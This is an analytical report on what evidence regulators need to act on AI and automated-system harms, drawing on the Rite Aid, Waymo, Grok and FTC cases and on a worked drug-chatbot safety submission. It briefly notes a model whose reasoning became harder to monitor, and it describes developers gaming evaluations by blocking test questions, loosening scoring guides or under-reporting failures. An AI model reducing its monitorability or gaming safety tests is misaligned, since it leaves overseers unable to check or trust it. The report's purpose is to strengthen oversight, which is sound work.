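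Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid settles FTC allegations regarding use of facial recognition technology* reports that Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition systems for five years and to set up a monitoring programme if it later wants to use them for certain purposes. Rite Aid told The Record, a news site, that the allegations concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores, and that it had ended the pilot before the FTC began investigating. If Rite Aid had fought the case, it might have argued that the system's benefits outweighed the harm, and an error rate would then have been much more useful to the FTC.

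### Waymo's cars and school buses

The US vehicle regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, on very little evidence. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one media report and no crashes. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car had driven around a school bus that was stopped with its lights flashing and its stop arm out while children were getting off.

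NHTSA inferred that similar incidents had very probably happened already, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. The inference was sensible because Waymo's cars share the same software and will tend to repeat the same mistake, whereas one human driver passing a bus is little evidence of what other drivers do.

US law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles or equipment with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, so the legal question was whether the cars had such a defect. NHTSA's existing order on crash reports didn't apply, because the cars hadn't hit anything.

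The best evidence came from the school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD). Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district searched its bus footage after hearing about the Atlanta case. Bus drivers had reported no incidents, but the cameras had recorded Waymo vehicles passing school buses 20 times. When the count was 19, the district wrote in a letter that the incidents averaged 1.5 a week. In one, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

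Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December. The next day, NHTSA sent the company a formal request for information, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) covers 3,067 driving systems and attributes the fault to a software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a bus but then drove on to get out of its way, because the software wrongly determined that they were blocking it. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It had updated every car between 5 and 17 November, so the recall required no further installation.

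The report explains the cause of the failure well but gives little evidence of how often it happens. It includes neither Waymo's rate of illegally passing school buses nor that of human drivers, which Waymo's board considered. The useful figure would be the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car drove past, which Waymo could presumably calculate from its cars' recordings. Violations per mile would be a poor measure because most miles don't include a stopped school bus.

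Austin ISD complained that five incidents had happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November to say the updates were in place. But Waymo didn't finish installing them until 17 November, so some of those cars might still have had the old software. The district also counted incidents from the start of the school year in August. Waymo didn't introduce the faulty release widely until mid-September, so any incidents before then may have had another cause.

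The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements, describes one incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

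This car would have passed the bus even if the November update had worked perfectly. Investigators learned why by examining this one case in detail, and a count of incidents before and after the recall wouldn't have revealed the reason. That reason calls for a different correction, perhaps better training for the assistants or a rule that the car stays stopped when its sensor data conflicts with their input.

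Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. The agency is examining whether the recall fixed the problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents it identified isn't public.

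Whether a majority of incidents after the update counts against Waymo depends on how long each period was. Suppose there were 18 incidents in the nine weeks before the update was complete and 27 in the next 27 school weeks. Then 60% came afterwards, although the weekly number had halved. Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March is also weak, because schools close for the summer and the first incident that Waymo traced to the faulty software led to no citation. Comparing the rate of incidents per encounter before and after the update would answer both objections. Even without that rate, NHTSA has enough reason to ask whether the remedy was adequate, because incidents continued after it.

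### Examples and a sample of Grok's images

Regulators investigating Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, could draw on both individual examples and a sampled estimate. Around the start of 2026, users had Grok turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January. Both asked whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risk of illegal content. Individual examples were enough to raise that question because they showed that a serious risk had become real.

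Between those two dates, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), which estimated that Grok had produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. The group took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had produced in that period, and judged 101 of them to be sexualised images of children. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which is narrow enough for almost any decision. Reviewers' judgments about whether a person looked under 18 are a larger source of uncertainty.

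Neither the images nor the count could show what X knew before it released the feature. When regulators enforce a legal duty to assess risks in advance, the company's own risk assessments and internal messages may matter more.

### The FTC's demands to AI developers

The FTC has also begun looking at the most advanced AI developers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

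A subpoena isn't an accusation, and these reports don't show what the FTC suspects. If it is pursuing deception, it might compare a company's public statements about its safeguards with internal records of how those safeguards performed, as it compared Workado's advertisement with the students' tests. If it is pursuing unfairness, it will need evidence of injury to consumers. Anthropic's break-ins would be hard to use as that evidence, because the victims were organisations that hadn't bought anything from Anthropic.

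### What these cases can't establish

These cases are too few to show which kind of evidence works best, and nobody outside the agencies knows how many complaints about AI they received and dropped, or why. An agency might have rejected fifty cases that rested on a few transcripts before it accepted one.

A complaint is also an argument for one side. The FTC chose which of Rite Aid's alerts to describe and had no duty to include alerts that correctly identified a shoplifter. Pieces, Workado and Rite Aid all settled, so no judge decided whether the evidence was good enough. Companies sometimes settle even when the case against them is weak, because fighting it would cost more. A contested case against an AI developer would probably require more evidence than these files contain, especially on how often the failure occurred and whether it caused the harm.

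### How much evidence should come before regulation

The agencies in these cases were applying existing laws. Legislators have a harder problem, because they must decide whether to write new rules before anyone has been badly hurt. Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), argue that scientific understanding and systematic analysis should inform those rules. They also want governments to use policy to produce evidence faster, rather than simply wait for it.

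In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is irreplaceable but argue that setting the standard too high leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because harms that are new or hard to measure will always have less evidence behind them. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They think regulation should first help people identify and study the risks, and they list 15 goals for it, including incident reports, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

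The tobacco comparison is powerful but selective. People remember it because smoking turned out to be deadly. Companies have presumably also asked for more evidence about products that turned out to be harmless, but those cases are seldom written about. The comparison supports a narrower point much better, that a government shouldn't depend on an industry for evidence about its own products. The California frontier policy report, which Bommasani helped to write, draws a similar lesson from tobacco and energy companies that knew more about the dangers than they told the public. It recommends more transparency and independent checks.

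Both sides would support rules that make companies produce evidence, so they are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. They are more likely to disagree about what a government should do while a danger is plausible but unmeasured.

Rite Aid's records support Casper and colleagues' argument. If the FTC had needed an error rate before it could act, Rite Aid would have benefited from never calculating one. Waymo's recall supports the demand for better evidence, at least about causes. The company corrected one fault within weeks, but its cars kept passing school buses, in at least one case for a reason the correction didn't address.

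The amount of evidence a legislature needs for a rule should probably depend on how much of a burden the rule would be if the fear behind it proved wrong. A handful of credible complaints could justify requiring employees to record whether each facial recognition alert was correct, since this would take them a few seconds per alert. A five-year ban on the technology would burden stores far more if the system turned out to be accurate, so a legislature should first want to know the error rate, which it could get from those records.

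## What published reports leave out and how a submission could be organised

Stores can't calculate an error rate for facial recognition alerts until employees record outcomes. AI developers already count trials and failures whenever they run a test, but they rarely publish the counts.

### What developers publish

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* includes a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, dating from 2023 to May 2025. Only one result in them gave exact numbers of both failures and trials for a harm that either occurred or didn't, presumably the 4 in 328 prompts from the Claude 2 model card. No document gave the correlation between related questions, so readers couldn't correct for it. Some later documents provide more detail, such as Anthropic's reports on its 2026 break-ins, which give the number of runs behind several of their rates.

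A more detailed survey uses STREAM, a standard for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria, each worth one point, half a point or nothing. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who all helped write STREAM, applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. OpenAI's best-reported test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19. None of the three reports gave an example question, a full account of how testers had elicited the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

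Such omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's designer ran the harder version, which requires the model to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. An official would probably worry much more about a model that matches experts than about one that only beats its predecessor.

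Reports on smaller models contain even less about safety. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting, then tried to fill in a short standard card for each of three models from public documents. For OLMo 2, they found a single average safety score across six sets of questions, which could hide a very poor result on one set. They found no specific safety tests for Qwen3-4B-Base. Google's announcement of Gemini Flash 2.0 mentioned a safety committee's review but not its findings. For all three models, they found no structured way for outsiders to challenge the published results.

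The largest survey covers capabilities as well as safety. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a separate project despite the similar name, combined about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It found that 96.5% of the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them.

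For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so chance may explain some of those differences. But an official who has one organisation's score should expect that another organisation could easily get a different one.

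The survey's figure on documentation is weaker evidence. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended information, or 3 of 28 fields. But Reuel and colleagues filled many of those fields from automatically generated descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. The median benchmark probably had no such description, so the 10.7% partly measures gaps in the database.

Developers also vary in how much they disclose about outside testing. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared eight developers, relying largely on what the companies told it. It found no mention of outside testing before release for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Google DeepMind and xAI said outsiders had tested their models but didn't name the testers. xAI reported the longest access, more than five weeks, but without the testers' names a regulator can't ask them how they used that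 time.

OpenAI named nine outside testers of GPT-5. The longest continuous access it gave any of them was two to three weeks, which is at most 15 business days. The EU code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. OpenAI had the final say on which of the testers' findings went into its system card.

### Fields in the proposed formats

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes a template of 22 fields, which a developer would fill in once for each model and type of harm. STREAM has 28 criteria, though some apply only to certain tests. A flaw report, such as the FLARE-AI form by Longpre and colleagues, has 17 to 30 fields and describes a single problem.

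Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make value judgments. These include deciding what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. A developer would state what it chose at each point and why, but the Office wouldn't tell it what to choose.

| Field | Red-team template | STREAM | Flaw report | Martino Lena's list |
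|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Type of harm and how it could happen | Same, plus who might cause it | Type of flaw and its impact | No |
| Model version | Model only | Exact version | Version and how the user reached it | No |
| Method | Type of search and trial unit | Elicitation, active safeguards, scoring | Steps to reproduce the flaw | No |
| Counts | Exact failures and trials | Number of questions and runs, with average or highest scores | No | No |
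| Uncertainty | Exact 95% bound, plus one corrected for related questions | Any suitable measure | No | No |
| Examples | No | At least one question and answer | The flaw itself | No |
| Positive control | Yes | No | No | No |
| Human comparison | No | Yes, or a reason for leaving it out | No | No |
| Coverage | Similarity to real use, rephrased questions, new attacks | Known limits of each test | No | No |
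| What would change the conclusion | Level of evidence required | Specific results, and whether the developer set them in advance | No | No |
| Reasons for value judgments | Only the cost of mistakes and the initial suspicion | Disagreements, and time allowed to interpret results | No | Yes |

The three formats for test results and flaws all include the hazard and the method, and two of them require the exact version. A regulator could adopt these fields now with little dispute. The formats differ more on uncertainty. The red-team template specifies the calculation, while STREAM lets testers choose a suitable one. This difference matters less if the regulator requires exact counts, because its staff can then calculate the basic bound themselves.

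In the red-team template, the developer states how serious a mistake would be and how much suspicion it had initially, so it can reduce the number of questions it needs by declaring that it had little. The regulator should set both values, because they affect how much evidence is enough. Some developers prefer to weigh all the results together instead of fixing a threshold. Reed and colleagues suggest that these developers still publish in advance an indicative set of results that would raise their estimate of the risk. The set wouldn't bind them, and they should revise their interpretation as they learn more.

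Martino Lena's list would record decisions that test results can't settle. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, released the model anyway, and said it wouldn't accept any further loss of monitorability. An exact count of monitoring failures would help an official assess the danger, but the official would also need to know why OpenAI accepted this much loss and no more.

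Long submissions are a problem mainly for outsiders. A pharmacist who notices that a model's answer could kill a patient can't supply a correlation between questions. Regulators should therefore have a short form for people who stumble on failures and a long one for developers. Outsiders may also be unable to report anonymously, since Longpre and colleagues found that only 3 of 12 existing reporting systems allow it.

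For the long form, developers could sensibly follow *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which lets them omit a category of evidence but recommends that they explain why it would be uninformative in their case. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether an omission was deliberate.

### A worked submission for the drug-advice chatbot

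Suppose the drug-advice company's submission covers version 4 of its chatbot and one hazard, which is that the chatbot approves a potentially fatal combination of two medicines. Users ask the chatbot 100,000 questions a day, and 20,000 of them are about combining medicines.

The company claims that, with its safety filter on, the chatbot approves a dangerous combination in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these questions. It counts an approval as a failure even if the chatbot adds "ask your pharmacist". The company says it chose the 1 in 1,000 limit because version 3 had met it. Before reading any results, the official can work out that the limit allows nearly 20 dangerous answers a day. The official can also object that the company's reason has nothing to do with how many patients might die.

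Testers drew 10,000 questions at random from October's logs. Pharmacists scored every answer and judged three dangerous, a rate of 0.03% with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.08%. Some medicines came up repeatedly, and correcting for this raises the bound to about 0.09%. The official can conclude that the rate is within the limit, provided the scoring was accurate and the sample represents the use that the claim covers. If the repetition had halved the effective sample size, the bound would have been about 0.11%, too high to support the claim.

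The company attaches transcripts of the three failures, the five worst failures it has found by any method, and 30 of the other answers, which the official picked at random. A pharmacist at the agency confirms that two of the three failures could have killed someone, and that all 30 of the other answers are safe. The official now knows how severe the failures are and that the company applies its definition sensibly. But 30 answers are far too few to confirm the rate, because up to 9.5% of the sample could still be dangerous answers that the scorers missed.

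To check the scorers, the company had mixed 60 answers it knew were dangerous into the 10,000. The scorers caught 58, so they probably catch at least 90% of dangerous answers. Even if they missed one in ten, the upper bound would stay just below 1 in 1,000.

The search record covers a separate effort in which five pharmacists each spent 40 hours trying to make the chatbot fail. They found 11 kinds of mistake, such as ignoring a patient's kidney disease. As a positive control, they also searched a copy that the company had altered to make 20 known kinds of mistake, and found 17 of them. They were not told which copy was which. Dividing 11 by 17/20 gives about 13, so about two kinds of mistake probably remain undiscovered, though there could be about six.

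The pharmacists stopped when their contracts ended, although they had found two new kinds of mistake on the last day. The official can conclude that the search works fairly well but ended too early, and can ask for another week.

The coverage list shows that the main test used only English questions about adults, because the pharmacists weren't qualified to score the rest. The other 8% of questions, or 1,600 a day, concern children or are in other languages. If the chatbot failed on 1% of those, it would give 16 dangerous answers a day, about as many as the upper bound allows for all the tested questions. The company has therefore proved a narrower claim than the one it made. The official can have the company correct the claim's wording, and test or block the remaining uses.

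Users sent the company nine incident reports in six months. In one, a patient went to hospital after using a pharmacy chain's app, which ran the chatbot without the filter. The 0.03% rate doesn't apply to that app, because the testers had the filter on. The official can order the company to turn on the filter in that app without waiting for a new rate.

Finally, the company states when it would withdraw its claim. It will test 10,000 new questions every month and withdraw the claim if it finds five or more dangerous answers. It will also withdraw the claim if it changes the model or finds another app without the filter. If the true rate of dangerous answers were 10 in 10,000, a monthly sample would contain at least five 97% of the time. But if the true rate were 3 in 10,000, chance alone would still produce five or more in about 18% of months. The official should therefore treat five dangerous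 answers as a reason to take a second sample before restricting the chatbot.

### Evidence for each decision

The same submission can be more than enough for one decision and useless for another. The table adds closing a file without action to the decisions discussed at the beginning. Officials do this often, and it requires surprisingly strong evidence.

| Decision | Forms of evidence needed | What would not be enough |
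|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | One reproducible example, or a few credible incident reports | A rumour without a transcript or any other detail that testers could check |
| Demanding documents | A legal duty that the documents bear on; a gap in the coverage list or search record helps to choose which ones | No failure is needed |
| Ordering a correction | Examples showing severity, and a comparison test or root cause analysis showing what to change | A failure rate alone |
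| Restricting or withdrawing a model | A failure rate with its bound, usage figures, examples graded by severity, and evidence that a milder order would fail | Selected examples, however alarming |
| Penalising a false claim | The exact claim, and evidence of the same kind: an example against "never", a rate against a number, test records against "our tests show" | A failure that the claim didn't cover |
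| Comparing models | Rates from the same test, with the same number of attempts and the scorer's error rates for each model | Counts of incidents or published examples |
| Writing a rule | Incidents or examples from several developers, or a well-founded forecast, and a cause that the rule would reach | One company's failure rate |
| Closing a file | A low upper bound, a search that passed a positive control, and a coverage list without serious gaps | An absence of reports, or "we searched and found nothing" |

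In an emergency, an official may have to impose a temporary restriction before all the evidence in the fourth row is available, and should order the missing tests at the same time.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* gives officials useful advice on describing incomplete evidence. They can say what share of a model's published results came from independent testers, or that a database contains no safety results for the model. They shouldn't call the model the safest or treat a missing result as a low score.

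### Cost and secrecy

The most obvious objection is the amount of work involved. In the worked submission, scoring 10,000 answers at two minutes each would take about 333 hours, and the search took another 200. A company that answers 100,000 medical questions a day can surely spare those hours, but a start-up with a few hundred users might not be able to. IAPS recommends reporting in proportion to risk. A small company could test fewer questions and make a weaker claim.

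Outside checks cost more because someone has to pay the auditors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) estimates that a pilot audit at a leading developer would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time but only 150 hours of the developer's staff time, not counting onboarding and system access.

Filling in most of the fields should take much less work than running the tests. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample entries for STREAM and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Developers could also save time by writing one report for several governments. IAPS designed its format for reports on internal use under the EU code and the California and New York laws.

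Trade secrecy justifies withholding some fields of a report more than others. A count of failures will seldom help a competitor, but a new way of eliciting a model's abilities might. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) weighs the benefits and risks of each kind of disclosure separately. Regulators should weigh each field separately too, so that one trade secret doesn't keep a whole report private.

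Hazardous details need similar treatment. A biological weapons test could reveal a dangerous method, but McCaslin and colleagues show how to black out the pathogen and the laboratory steps in a sample question and still convey its difficulty. If a developer can't publish a detail even in redacted form, STREAM lets it show the detail to an independent body, which then publishes a statement about what it saw. An official should check that the statement gives specifics, such as "the testers had the filters off and made 25 attempts per question", rather than just "we reviewed the method".

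*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, based on who can see the test materials. Authors who publish the materials could make ordinary claims. Authors who show them only to confidential reviewers could make strong but qualified claims. Authors who won't show them even in confidence could mention the result as background, but couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

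Regulators should adopt that last rule. A developer could still withhold evidence from the AI Office where the law allows, but it couldn't rely on that evidence to defend its model. The reviewers in this proposal could also reject the authors' choice of tier, which matters because developers will be tempted to call embarrassing evidence dangerous. The public should still get a summary with the claim, the counts, the bound, the known gaps and the reason for each redaction.

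### Gaming and too few staff

Developers could also train a model to do well on whatever measure a regulator adopts. The drug-advice company could block the exact questions in its test and leave the chatbot just as dangerous on all the others. To prevent this, the regulator could draw new questions from the logs after the company has finalised the model version. It could also have an independent body keep a secret set of questions about cases that rarely appear in the logs.

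Changing the scoring guide can raise a model's pass rate even if the model stays the same. *ASSERT* (2026), a paper on auditing AI systems with generated conversations, points out that a more detailed guide can lower this rate. Suppose an answer must meet ten criteria, and the judge independently makes the mistake of failing a good answer on each one 1% of the time. About 9.6% of good answers will then fail, compared with 1% under a single criterion. A developer could therefore look safer by using a less detailed guide. The regulator should set the guide before the test and compare developers' pass rates only if they used the same guide.

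Compliance with a reporting standard can become the goal. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examined audits of software that interprets DNA mixtures for crime laboratories. Every audit measured how accurately the software detected and excluded people, but most left out of those experiments the badly degraded DNA that laboratories often have to analyse. One audit tested precision on a single sample and another on eight, and none discussed whether its sample size was large enough. Similarly, STREAM acknowledges that a report on a badly designed test can get full marks if it describes the test properly. Regulators should therefore avoid publishing a total score, because developers would try to raise it by filling in whichever fields were easiest.

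An agency with 36 evaluation staff can't read every submission closely, but software could at least find the blank fields. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. But they found 947 different section names in the documents they analysed, and information about a model's use appeared under 97 labels. If a regulator standardised the field names, software could check submissions more reliably and compare them across companies.

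Officials also need short summaries. Reuel and colleagues generate a plain-language view and a technical view from the same record, so an official can start with "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented" and check the technical view for which settings are missing if they matter. This is safer than letting a developer write the summary separately, because the developer could then leave out an awkward field.

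To catch a company that recorded 3 dangerous answers when there were really 30, the agency has to check the original answers, because neither software nor a summary will reveal the difference. It could do this for a random selection of submissions. If it audited one in ten, a developer that sent a misleading report every six months would have a 47% chance of facing at least one audit within three years. The agency could raise that chance by also auditing any developer whose choices on Martino Lena's list differ sharply from everyone else's.
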